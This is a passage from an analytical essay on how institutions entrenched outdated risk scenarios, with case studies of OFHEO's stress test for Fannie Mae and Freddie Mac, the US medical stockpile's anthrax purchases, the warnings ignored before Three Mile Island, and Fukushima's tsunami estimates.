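The scenario was hard to change partly because the 1992 law required OFHEO to invite public comment on the test, publish it, and make it specific enough for anyone with the data to apply. Mark Kinsey, then the agency's acting director, told Congress in 1999 that "the model can't be a black box", because the companies had to be able to anticipate their capital requirements. OFHEO therefore printed all the scenarios, equations and parameters in the Federal Register, the government's official journal for new rules. After that, OFHEO had to draft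 a proposal and answer comments before making any material change, including comments from the two companies whose costs the change would raise.

Frame and colleagues think politics made this worse. OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget, and the companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After the agency investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial 2005 budget required that Falcon be replaced before it could receive the money. Staff who saw this would have had good reason to postpone an unpopular change.

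Procedure made the rule harder to change, but OFHEO could still change it. The agency proposed one set of amendments in December 2001 and issued them in February 2002, and it made technical corrections in December 2006. The economists present their account as a belief, and they have no document showing that anyone at the agency considered re-estimating the model and dropped the idea because they feared the companies.

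The frozen parameters are therefore stronger evidence of entrenchment than the mild scenario. OFHEO had the authority to change the parameters and access to the loan data that would have exposed the problem. Through 2006, the re-estimated model predicted ten-year default rates one to three percentage points higher than the original did. Re-estimating an existing model is routine work for statisticians, so the agency's dependence on Congress and its legal duties explain the inaction better than cost does. But it is unclear whether anyone at OFHEO ever re-estimated the model. If no one did, the evidence of higher default rates remained in data that the agency had not analyzed. The mild scenario is weaker evidence because most of the financial world also underestimated how far house prices could fall. Even critics who wanted a tougher test sometimes focused on other risks. A 2006 Cato Institute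 article, for example, urged OFHEO to make the test measure interest-rate risk more accurately.

### A transparent rule or an adaptable one

Publishing a test that sets how much capital a company must hold lets managers plan, lets investors check the regulator's work, and prevents officials from quietly relaxing the standard for a favoured firm. Publication also allowed three economists to find the flaws in the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac test, though only after the rescue.

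The drawback is that companies learn to pass the test, much as AI developers can learn to score well on public benchmarks, which then lose their value. A speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing pointed out that Fannie Mae would have failed the 1999 draft of the test on its figures for September 1996 and June 1997. By March 2002, it passed. In the three years after the draft appeared, its use of derivatives, contracts that can offset losses from interest-rate moves, grew by 172%, and Freddie Mac's grew by 248%. OFHEO credited this hedging for the good results. The hedging protected against one of the dangers in the test but did little against the mortgage losses that later caused both companies to fail.

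*Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (2013), an earlier draft of the economists' study, goes further and says that publication allowed the companies to take on risks the model measured poorly, such as loans to people with weak credit histories. This is possible, but the 2015 version found only a modest decline in the companies' lending standards. There is much stronger evidence that OFHEO failed to close the gaps in the model than that the companies exploited them.

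The Federal Reserve, which has tested the largest American banks since 2009, recently faced the same choice. Bank trade groups sued it in December 2024, demanding a chance to comment on its models and scenarios before it used them to set capital requirements. Michael Barr, one of its governors, cited the 2015 study in an April 2025 dissent (Federal Reserve, 2025). That September, in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr (2025) again used Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a warning that public comment can make a model rigid. He also said that some banks in the late 2010s had bought cheap, short-term hedges that cut their projected losses by billions of dollars but would have become too expensive to maintain in a real recession.

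In a further dissent the next month, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted a "one-way ratchet", in which banks object to whatever raises their requirements and say nothing about risks the models underestimate. He also feared that banks would neglect their own methods and copy the regulator's, so that the whole system would miss the same risks. He preferred to stop using the tests to set capital requirements, so that officials could change the tests freely, and to raise the fixed requirements to compensate. He conceded that fixed requirements would fit individual banks less closely.

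The other governors disagreed. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board approved the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 and will seek public comment on its scenarios and models every year. From 2028 the board will also average each bank's results over two years, according to the Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (凤凰网, 2026). The board expects this to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

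Under the new arrangement, the Federal Reserve must publish a scenario every year, whereas OFHEO had no fixed date for reopening its rule. This requirement makes the scenario less likely to stay unchanged, but it offers less protection against unchanged models, because officials short of time can keep last year's equations and avoid another round of objections from the banks.

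## The US medical stockpile: money tied to anthrax

OFHEO's scenario lasted because the agency had written it into a rule. Repeated purchases similarly preserved the founding scenario of the *Strategic National Stockpile*, the US government's emergency reserve of drugs, vaccines and medical supplies. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) started the stockpile in 1999 to respond to chemical and biological attacks, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022). A biological attack came two years later, in the autumn of 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax, a bacterium that can kill people who inhale its spores. Five people died.

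After the attacks, officials also wanted treatments for other possible weapons, but drug companies had developed few because they saw no market for them. President Bush proposed Project BioShield to solve this problem in his 2003 State of the Union address, and Congress passed it the next year. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* describes the program's central feature as a guarantee that the government would buy a successful product.

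### From a listed threat to a repeat order

The process begins with a *material threat determination*, in which the Secretary of Homeland Security finds that a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent threatens the country enough to affect national security. HHS then assesses what exposure would do to public health and which drugs or vaccines the country needs. ASPR, the HHS agency that manages the stockpile, names ten biological threats with such a determination in its *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026). The ten include anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola, but not influenza or any coronavirus.

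Once a threat was listed, HHS could draw on a reserved fund. Congress set aside $5.593 billion for 2004 to 2013 so that companies would not have to rely on a new vote every year. HHS could sign a contract up to eight years before it expected delivery. At first it could pay only after receiving a substantial part of the order, so companies and their investors bore the risk that a product would fail. In 2006 Congress let HHS pay up to half the contract's value earlier.

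HHS signed the first contract in November 2004 with VaxGen, which agreed to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for about $877 million. HHS cancelled the contract two years later, after VaxGen missed a milestone. Between 2005 and 2007, HHS also ordered almost 29 million doses of the existing, licensed vaccine from another company, Emergent BioSolutions, for $691 million. That was about $24 a dose, roughly twice VaxGen's price. The comparison is too favorable to VaxGen, which never delivered, but a second supplier would have given HHS some bargaining power.

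The doses also expire. GAO puts the shelf life of an anthrax vaccine at four years, although officials can extend the expiration dates of some products after testing them. To keep at least 10 million doses on hand from 2006 to 2011, HHS had to buy 29 million. In 2008 it agreed to pay $405 million for another 14.5 million, or about $28 each. At that price, replacing 10 million doses every four years would cost about $70 million a year, not counting storage and delivery.

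HHS paid for the 2008 order from the stockpile's annual budget instead of the BioShield fund. BioShield money can go only to threats with a material threat determination, whereas the law lets the health secretary decide which threats the stockpile should cover, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile* explains. But when products first bought with BioShield money expired, officials had to use the annual budget to replace them. This tied much of that budget to anthrax, though no law required it, and left less for anything else.

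By 2011 Congress had cancelled or transferred $1.461 billion of the BioShield reserve, more than a quarter of the total. Most of this went to developing products against the same kinds of threat as the reserve covered. Only $137 million, or 2.4% of the original fund, went to pandemic influenza. An unknown part of another $304 million paid for basic research on emerging infectious diseases. In 2009 President Obama asked for permission to buy influenza products with the reserve, and congressional negotiators refused.

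Industry representatives argued that such transfers made it harder for companies to raise capital. This was a reasonable concern, because a guaranteed market is worth little to an investor if the next Congress can spend the money elsewhere. But the guarantee also made it hard for officials to respond when another threat began to look more serious. Many experts thought the best additions to the stockpile would be drugs that worked against several agents, including unknown ones. The law allowed HHS to buy them, but up to 2011 every BioShield contract was for a product aimed at a single agent, an approach known as "one bug, one drug".

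### How much went to anthrax

In March 2021 *The New York Times* published an investigation of the stockpile based on more than 40,000 pages of documents and interviews with more than 60 people. It reported that purchases of Emergent's anthrax vaccine had taken up a large share of an annual budget of about half a billion dollars, while masks and other pandemic supplies repeatedly lost out. Accounts of the share differ. *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2021) gives it as "more than half" in one place and "nearly half" over the last decade in another. *Amid controversy, Biden cancels Emergent Biosolutions visit* (Buntz, 2021) puts it at almost half over ten years.

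"Nearly half" is the safer figure. GAO does not report spending on Emergent's anthrax vaccine separately, but its data allow a rough check. From fiscal year 2015 through 2021, HHS spent $1.7 billion on four anthrax and smallpox products from a single manufacturer. That averages $243 million a year, a little under half of even the stockpile's smallest annual appropriation in the decade to 2022 ($522 million). The check is rough because the $1.7 billion includes smallpox products and some BioShield money, and may leave out Emergent's newer anthrax vaccine.

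Excluding Covid-19 relief money, HHS committed $4.8 billion to products for the stockpile in those seven years, and nearly $3.5 billion of it was for anthrax and smallpox. About $6 million, or 0.1%, went to protective equipment such as masks, gloves and gowns. From 2015 to 2019, HHS placed no protective-equipment order worth more than $1 million.

In 2020 the national need for critical supplies quickly exceeded what the stockpile held. The HHS Office of Inspector General titled its 2023 audit *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively*.

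It is harder to say how much of the mask shortage resulted from spending on anthrax. In 2020 and 2021, HHS used relief money to buy about $5.5 billion of ventilators and protective equipment for the stockpile, well above the nearly $3.5 billion it committed to anthrax and smallpox products from 2015 to 2021. Cancelling every anthrax order would therefore not have paid for the equipment needed in a pandemic, at least at 2020 prices. But a few tens of millions of dollars a year could have stocked many more masks for the first weeks. The HHS Office of Inspector General also pointed to the risks of relying on foreign suppliers and on just-in-time deliveries, which leave little stock for an emergency.

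### One main buyer and one licensed supplier

Emergent, which made the four products in GAO's analysis, sold some of them to foreign governments, but its financial filings described the US government as its principal customer. After VaxGen's contract failed, Emergent was HHS's only supplier of a licensed anthrax vaccine. GAO notes that a market this small gives other companies little reason to develop a competing product, so Emergent and HHS were likely to remain dependent on each other.

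This dependence affected how officials planned. In 2016 they prioritized buying five products, including the four for anthrax and smallpox, so that manufacturers could keep producing them. They also told GAO that, unless the intelligence or the threats changed, they deliberately kept the recommended types and quantities stable because companies need consistency. Most of the recommendations in the 2015 stockpile review were the same in 2021.

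HHS also skipped its annual reviews of those recommendations for 2017, 2018 and 2019 while it reorganised the group of experts who advised on the reviews, and nobody was responsible for completing the work. Staff planned purchases for 2020 to 2022 largely from the 2016 review and concentrated on replacing priority products as they expired. Like British officials, they were reusing an old assessment, but in the US the missed reviews also meant that staff chose what to buy largely on the basis of contracts and expiry dates.

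Personal ties brought Emergent and the government closer. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis's *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021) reports that Robert Kadlec consulted for the company from 2012 to 2015, for at least $360,000. He later became the HHS official in charge of preparedness and awarded Emergent large contracts, including a $261 million order for anthrax vaccine and a ten-year, $2 billion contract for smallpox vaccine, both in 2019. In company papers from early 2021, Emergent praised its chairman, Fuad El-Hibri, for "leveraging his critical relationships with key customers, Congress, and other stakeholders."

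Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the memo about a Republican administration, and they say these facts raise questions about Kadlec's role. The facts do not show that he changed a decision about anthrax. His consulting work mostly concerned biosecurity abroad, and the 2019 anthrax order used an option in an existing contract. The *Times* concluded that the financial interests of a few companies, including Emergent, had largely driven the stockpile's budget. This may be right, but an official with no ties to Emergent would also have faced expiring doses and a single supplier. The stockpile's dependence on that supplier is much better documented than any improper influence.

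The government also kept buying from Emergent after a serious failure. In early 2021 the company contaminated up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine at its Baltimore plant, after inspectors and customers had repeatedly warned it about poor controls there. HHS had already paid Emergent more than $271 million to reserve manufacturing capacity. The government later signed a contract worth nearly $400 million for 18 months' production of anthrax vaccine, according to Endpoints News' *Emergent lands another big money contract from BARDA for anthrax*. With a second supplier, it could at least have considered buying elsewhere.

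### The case for the purchases

Defenders of the purchases can point out that somebody had used anthrax to kill Americans. Inhaled anthrax is often curable if doctors treat it early but can be fatal if they start late, so medicines need to be ready before an attack. The disease also occurs naturally. HHS supplied vaccine to people who might have been exposed while examining dead cattle in Wyoming in 2024 and in Utah in 2026, and in 2024 it sent an antibody treatment for a patient in Louisiana. Such small incidents justify keeping some anthrax products, but they are little help in judging whether the country needs tens of millions of doses.

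A better argument for large, regular orders is that the supplier depends on them. A factory that makes a vaccine for one government will probably close if the orders stop, and reopening it could take years. ASPR warns that the country may lose products with no sustainable commercial market, along with the money it spent developing them. Masks normally had many makers and buyers, so it seemed reasonable to leave them to the market and spend scarce public money on products nobody else would buy. That reasoning failed in 2020, when hospitals everywhere needed masks at once.

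Stockpile managers also had little dependable money for pandemics. Congress often paid for outbreak responses through emergency laws, as it did for swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, and officials could not count on such money between emergencies. In most years since 2009, Congress gave the stockpile at least as much as the president requested, but officials told GAO that the requests did not always reflect the stockpile's needs because it had to compete with other priorities. The administrations that wrote the requests were therefore partly responsible for the stockpile's funding problems.

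Outside experts also did not generally say that the country was buying too much anthrax vaccine. Before 2011, the Institute of Medicine (the health arm of the National Academies) and a federal biodefence board both examined the government's biodefence work and called for better coordination and more money to develop and buy countermeasures, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2013, two HHS advisory bodies warned that the stockpile's responsibilities were growing faster than its budget.

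Even before Covid-19, there was evidence against focusing on anthrax. By 2016 the stockpile had been used to respond to swine flu, Ebola and Zika, all natural outbreaks, and swine flu had shown that a respiratory virus could spread through the country within months. Several annual reviews proposed reducing the stock of anthrax vaccine, and in 2015 officials proposed cutting both vaccine and antibiotics. These proposals were made to save money, however, and HHS later cited them as examples of trade-offs that increased risk. They show that officials considered alternatives, but not that anyone had concluded the threat of anthrax was smaller.

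The case for entrenchment is therefore stronger for the quantities than for the decision to keep planning for anthrax, which a sensible planner could have made throughout. Institutional dependence better explains why the recommended quantities changed so little, why officials bought products partly to keep factories running, and why protective equipment received almost no money for years. Cost alone can't explain the neglect of protective equipment, because a modest order of masks would have cost little compared with the anthrax contracts.

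### Priorities in 2026

ASPR's July 2026 budget plan ranks emerging respiratory diseases and drug-resistant microbes as the highest priorities. It estimates that four health agencies need $66.9 billion for the fiscal years 2025 to 2029, about 65% of it for emerging diseases and for products that work against several threats. Pandemic influenza is the largest single threat in the plan. Anthrax accounts for $1.40 billion, or about 2%. Congress has also required a programme for "Disease X", the placeholder for an unknown pathogen. The programme develops vaccine methods and manufacturing capacity that companies can adapt quickly.

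These figures are officials' estimates of what they need, made without regard to competing priorities. If funding stays at the level proposed for 2026, the agencies will receive about half of the $66.9 billion. Much of the shift therefore depends on increases that Congress has not approved. The BioShield restriction also remains in force, so BioShield money cannot be spent on a new virus that has no material threat determination.

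ASPR also plans to transfer up to 13 more BioShield products to the stockpile by 2029, including Cyfendus, Emergent's newer anthrax vaccine. It reduced its earlier budget estimates for Cyfendus because they exceeded past appropriations and existing manufacturing levels, and now budgets only $30 million a year from the stockpile's own funds. That is far below the $261 million order of 2019, although HHS can still use other funds for the vaccine.

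Buying and replenishing all 13 products would cost the stockpile an estimated $2.8 billion over the five years, with anthrax and smallpox products making up 44% of the total. Each product is for a named threat. If the stockpile's annual budget stays at the $750 million proposed for 2026, the 13 products would take up about 70% of its budget over that period.

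## Three Mile Island: an earlier warning that was set aside

American reactor safety planning in the 1970s began with one scenario, the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe. It kept that focus even though several engineers warned in writing that a much smaller leak could be dangerous. The head of reactor regulation at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent a member of the public a draft chapter from the agency's inquiry into Three Mile Island (Denton, 1980). The chapter traces such warnings back to a 1971 letter from Belgium. None of these warnings changed what the plant's operators did during the accident on 28 March 1979.

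### The large pipe break

In a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, pumps drive water past the fuel, where it picks up heat, and then through steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to turn a turbine. The cooling water runs at 500 to 600 degrees Fahrenheit, but high pressure keeps it from boiling. In Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979), John Kemeny, the mathematician who chaired the presidential commission on the accident, compared the arrangement to a pressure cooker. A tank called the *pressurizer*, which holds water and steam, keeps the pressure steady. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve on top of the tank opens.

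Reactor fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6% of full power, and it can melt if water no longer covers it. Regulators therefore asked what would happen if the largest pipe broke in two and water poured out of both ends. This break dominated the *design basis*, the set of events that engineers must build a plant to withstand. In 1973, after long hearings, the NRC's predecessor ruled that emergency cooling had to keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit in such an accident.

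A break that size could empty the reactor in less than a minute, too fast for any operator to respond. Engineers therefore made the emergency cooling start automatically and put most of their effort into proving that the equipment would work. They also had to analyze smaller breaks, but mainly to make sure they had found the worst case. This made sense for the equipment, since a system that can replace the water lost through a large hole can generally replace what escapes through a small one. But a small leak can go on for hours, which gives operators time to intervene, and the engineers paid little attention to the possibility that operators would turn the pumps off.

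Operators trained on a simulator run by Babcock & Wilcox, the company that designed the reactor. The simulator could not reproduce a leak in which the pressurizer's water level rose while the pressure fell. Instructors taught operators never to let the pressurizer fill completely, or "go solid", because without a cushion of steam a small change in temperature can cause a large jump in pressure. That was good advice for most situations they were likely to meet.

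There was already evidence that small leaks deserved more attention. In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, a three-year attempt to calculate the risks of nuclear power. The study estimated that the smallest class of leak was about ten times as likely as a large rupture.

### The leak at Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, Davis-Besse, a new Babcock & Wilcox plant in Ohio, was running at 9% of full power when a false signal cut off the water supply to a steam generator. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, describes what followed in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

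With less heat leaving through the steam generators, the cooling water warmed up and expanded. The pressure rose until the relief valve opened, and the valve stuck open after the pressure came back down. Coolant escaped through it, and the falling pressure triggered the emergency pumps. As the pressure dropped further, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so its level gauge climbed while the reactor was losing water. The operators had no direct measure of how much water covered the fuel and relied on that gauge. They thought the pressurizer was about to fill completely with water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. It took them about 20 minutes to work out that the relief valve was open and to close a second valve in the same line.

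The fuel survived because the reactor was new and had been running at low power, so it had little leftover heat to boil away the remaining water. A reactor at Beznau in Switzerland, designed by another company, Westinghouse, had a similar fault at full power in 1974. Its pressurizer level rose off the top of the scale, but the operators recognised that the valve was open within two or three minutes. The NRC's inquiry found no indication of how they recognised it.

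| Event | Reactor power | Time until operators stopped the leak | Damage to the fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beznau, August 1974 | 100% | 2 to 3 minutes | none |
| Davis-Besse, September 1977 | 9% | about 20 minutes | none |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | 97% | 2 hours 22 minutes | about half the core melted |

Beznau avoided serious damage because its operators diagnosed the problem quickly, and Davis-Besse did because its reactor was running at low power. An engineer who compared the two incidents could have seen that a slow diagnosis at high power would be much worse.

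### Where each warning stopped

Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox did see this. One of them, Joseph Kelly, urged managers on 1 November 1977 to give customers clearer instructions on when operators could stop the emergency pumps. J. F. Walters, from the department that advised customers, replied that the operators at Davis-Besse had acted correctly given their training. Walters was right about that, but Kelly's point was that the training was wrong.

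Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, took up the matter in two memos to another manager, Jim Taylor, in February 1978, warning that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. The customer department worried that the instructions Dunn proposed would cause plants to go solid, and in August its manager, Donald Hallman, asked a colleague, Bruce Karrasch, to settle the question. Karrasch treated it as routine and passed it to his staff. When the accident happened seven months later, Hallman's department still had no clear answer and had not sent out the instructions. Kelly and Dunn later testified before the Kemeny Commission, which entered the memos as exhibits.

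Carl Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, had developed a similar concern through his own analysis. He thought Babcock & Wilcox plants were vulnerable to very small leaks. TVA sent his report to the manufacturer in April 1978. Babcock & Wilcox took about nine months to reply and did not change its guidance to operators.

Michelson's report also reached the regulator, somewhat by accident. In the autumn of 1977 he gave a handwritten copy to Jesse Ebersole, a close friend who sat on the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Ebersole used it to question an Oregon power company about a plant it wanted to build. Sanford Israel, an NRC reviewer, then connected the report and Ebersole's questions with the event at Davis-Besse. In January 1978 he drafted a note, which his branch chief Thomas Novak signed, asking reviewers to check that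 operators would know when they could safely stop the pumps. This was more than a year before the accident, but the note applied only to future plants. Three Mile Island's second reactor received its operating licence four weeks after the note.

That reactor had its own warning on 29 March 1978, when the relief valve opened after a loss of control power. An NRC regional official reported this to headquarters. The plant's owner then added a light to the control room, but it showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. The light would go out when the signal stopped, even if the valve had stuck open.

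Earlier that month, a California plant had lost power to some of its instruments. In response, Babcock & Wilcox told its representatives at customers' plants that pressurizer level and system pressure together assured that the reactor was full of water. A careful reader would have known not to trust the level alone. According to Denton's enclosure, the company wrote to every site except Three Mile Island.

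James Creswell, an NRC inspector responsible for Davis-Besse, got his concerns furthest up the hierarchy. In January 1979 he submitted six of them for review by a licensing board, and in March, days before the accident, he took some of them personally to two of the NRC's commissioners.

### The accident of March 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The relief valve opened and stuck open, but its light on the control panel went out. The emergency pumps started about two minutes later. The pressurizer level rose, and within five minutes of the start of the accident the operators sharply cut the flow of emergency water. They made the same mistake as the crew at Davis-Besse, but with far more heat left in the fuel. The Kemeny Commission concluded in October 1979 that the reactor would not have suffered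 serious damage if the operators had left the pumps running.

Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant. About 2.5 million curies of noble gases escaped, and about 15 curies of iodine-131, which is more dangerous because it collects in the thyroid gland. For comparison, a reactor in Connecticut released nearly 3 million curies of noble gases during routine operation in 1975, before stricter limits took full effect.

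Both investigations found that the operators had made errors, but neither blamed the accident on those errors alone. The NRC's inquiry concluded that regulators and manufacturers had studied earlier incidents almost entirely to learn about hardware. Engineers usually worry that a machine will fail to act when it should, and they had thought about operators the same way. The inquiry argued that the greater worry with people is that they will act when they shouldn't. After Davis-Besse, a regulator could confirm that the company had repaired the valve and consider the matter closed, even though the crew's decision to shut off the pumps was the more important finding.

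### Dismissed, lost or never assigned

The industry failed to act on the warnings for several different reasons. Walters came closest to dismissing one, though he gave Kelly a reason. His department was partly judging guidance it had helped to deliver, so a review by someone with no stake in the existing training might have helped. Dunn's proposal was lost because Hallman's reasonable question about it went unanswered. A deadline and a list of open safety questions would probably have been enough to fix that.

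Israel and Novak could instruct reviewers of new plants, but neither was responsible for asking whether the lesson in Israel's note applied to plants already in service. Better tracking would not have helped much, because the note reached the people on its distribution list. No NRC office was responsible for taking a finding from one plant and making somebody act on it at the others. Most of the record points to this problem. Hardly anyone told the engineers that their physics was wrong, and several people agreed with them, but almost nobody had both the duty and the power to change what operators did.

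These warnings stand out more in hindsight than they did at the time. Plants were sending the NRC thousands of event reports, most of them about minor faults. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards did not publish its review of the reports from 1976 to 1978 until September 1979.

Three Mile Island is a very clear example of setting aside outlier evidence, but by the tests for entrenchment it is only a moderately strong case. The evidence was available and reached managers who could have acted on it. Cost does not explain their inaction well, because new instructions would have required some analysis and a letter to customers. Institutional dependence explains much of the training and licensing, which engineers had built around the large break and the fear of going solid. It is less convincing for Hallman's unanswered question, which ordinary muddle explains about as well.

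### Scoring near misses

In 1979 the NRC created an Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data and chose Michelson as its first director. The office was separate from the staff who licensed plants, so its engineers could criticise designs that they had not approved themselves. A rule that took effect in 1984 standardised the event reports that plants had to submit and required the reports to describe operators' actions as well as equipment failures.

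The power companies also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979. It sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect each plant. Managers at those companies have a strong reason to care about safety at each other's plants, since a serious accident at one could shut down the rest. The institute keeps its detailed assessments confidential, which encourages candour but makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the system works.

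The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimates how close each reported event came to disaster. Its main measure is the *conditional core damage probability*:

P(core damage | event)

The conditional core damage probability is the chance that an event would have gone on to damage the core, given the equipment still available. Analysts start from the failures that occurred and work through the further failures needed for damage. The NRC calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

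Suppose a relief valve has stuck open, and the core will be damaged only if operators miss the leak and the emergency pumps deliver too little water. If the chances of these failures are 1 in 10 and 1 in 20 (invented numbers) and the two are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 200. But operators who misread the pressurizer level may both leave the valve open and turn off the pumps. If missing the leak raises the chance of too little water to 1 in 2, the chance of both failures is 1 in 20, ten times higher. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how well analysts understand the operators, which the industry had neglected before 1979.

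### The corroded reactor head

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found serious damage to the lid of the reactor vessel, and the plant began an extended shutdown (Performance, Safety, and Health Associates, *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, 2003). Coolant had leaked through a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes that carry the control-rod drives through the lid, and the boric acid in it had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held in the coolant at that spot.

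For this kind of fault, analysts estimate how much it raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. The precursor programme estimated an increase of about 6 in 1,000 for Davis-Besse, including the effect of other faults found at the plant. NIRS (2002), a group that campaigns against nuclear power, quotes an NRC staff figure of 6.6 in 100,000 a year for the plant's ordinary risk of core damage. The faults therefore added about 90 times a normal year's risk, though this ratio is only approximate because the two figures come from different calculations.

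The programme recognised how serious the damage was, but it did not publish the estimate until more than two years after workers had found the hole. Analysts can score only what somebody has noticed and reported, and the same limit would apply to AI incident reports. The corrosion had grown for years without causing a sudden event. Staff had seen boric acid deposits on the lid and rust clogging the building's air filters, but treated them as maintenance problems.

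The NRC also had a more direct warning from cracked nozzles at similar plants, which had led it to ask for inspections in 2001. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002, and they compromised on 16 February. The NRC had some grounds for accepting a short delay, since its staff had estimated the risk and the company had promised extra precautions. But the estimate covered cracked nozzles and did not include a large hole in the lid. In May 2004, GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* found that the NRC's process for deciding on the delay lacked credibility, and that its oversight had not produced an accurate picture of the plant's safety.

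According to Nuclear Engineering International, FirstEnergy said its staff had thought a leaking nozzle improbable. They knew cracks would come eventually, but Davis-Besse was relatively new and they expected other plants to have the problem first. The NRC answered that the probability of unacceptable events is always low, and that the company had behaved as though this one "can't happen". That was fair criticism, but the NRC had also let the plant keep running. GAO reported that it and the NRC had already identified problems in NRC programmes that contributed to the incident, and that those problems persisted in 2004.

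## Fukushima: a regulator dependent on the industry it regulated

At Davis-Besse the American regulator at least wanted an earlier inspection than the owner did, but Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) seldom opposed the companies it supervised, even over dangers it had discussed with them for years. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami then flooded its emergency generators and electrical panels. The operators could not cool the fuel, which melted in three reactors. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

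Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up its own inquiry. After hearing from 1,167 people, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012) called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant.

### Six figures for one wave

In 1966, TEPCO based its first design height on a single observation, the highest water on record at the nearby port of Onahama. The water had reached 3.1 metres in the tsunami that crossed the Pacific after the 1960 earthquake in Chile.

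In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunami heights. Engineers start from earthquakes in the historical record, simulate the wave each would send to the site, vary the position and angle of the fault, and keep the highest result. For Fukushima Daiichi the method gave a height of 5.7 metres. Okuyama writes in *TEPCO and its governance* that the calculation assumed no major tsunami earthquake would occur off Fukushima itself.

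| Year | Height above sea level | Method | Did TEPCO adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | highest water recorded at Onahama | yes |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | the civil engineers' method | yes |
| 2008 | 15.7 m | source of an 1896 tsunami, moved south to lie off Fukushima | no |
| 2008 | about 9 m | model of the Jogan tsunami of 869 | no |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | the civil engineers' method with newer seabed and tide data | yes |
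| 2011 | about 14 m | water level at the plant on 11 March | |

The buildings of the four worst-hit reactors stood 10 metres above the sea, and the seawater cooling pumps stood at 4 metres. The plant's safety therefore depended on whether a wave could exceed 10 metres, a possibility that the civil engineering society's method did not account for. The Investigation Commission found that the society had chosen the method through an unclear process, with improper involvement by the power companies. NISA accepted it as a standard without examining whether it was valid.

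### The evidence against the design height

The first serious challenge came in July 2002, five months after the society published its method. The government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion assessed the same coast and concluded that a magnitude-8 tsunami earthquake (one that raises a much larger wave than its shaking would suggest) could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. Its seismologists counted three such earthquakes in about 400 years, or one every 133 years. If they strike at random and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next 30 years is

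1 − e^(−30/133) ≈ 20%

Each earthquake breaks roughly a quarter of the trench, so the chance for any one stretch was about 6% over 30 years, or roughly 1 in 500 a year. That is high for an event that could disable a nuclear plant. But there was no historical record of such an earthquake off Fukushima, and the headquarters later rated its confidence in both the location and the probability as C on a scale from A to D.

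In August 2002, a NISA official asked TEPCO to simulate a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. A TEPCO engineer wrote in an email, which surfaced years later in residents' lawsuits, that he had resisted for about 40 minutes. NISA dropped the request after the company promised to study the hazard probabilistically instead.

Geologists were meanwhile studying an earthquake and flood of 869, in the Jogan era, which a court chronicle says drowned about a thousand people in north-eastern Japan. From around 1990 researchers found sand from the flood far inland on the Sendai plain, north of the plant, and by 2008 they had enough deposits to model the fault. TEPCO ran that model and got a wave of about 9 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, below the reactor buildings but well above the pumps. In June 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura asked at a NISA expert meeting why TEPCO's earthquake report had left out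 the Jogan earthquake. NISA accepted the report the following month and deferred tsunamis to a final version, which TEPCO never delivered.

In 2006, after the Indian Ocean tsunami had flooded a pump at a plant in India, NISA formed a study group, which heard that a wave reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. According to the Investigation Commission, NISA and TEPCO both knew this from then on, and neither acted on it.

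### The 15.7-metre estimate

In September 2006, after the government revised its earthquake guidelines, NISA asked every power company to check its existing plants against them. The companies had to consider any tsunami they could reasonably expect during a plant's lifetime, even one with a very low probability. Okuyama reconstructs TEPCO's response from court records, most of which became public only between 2017 and 2019.

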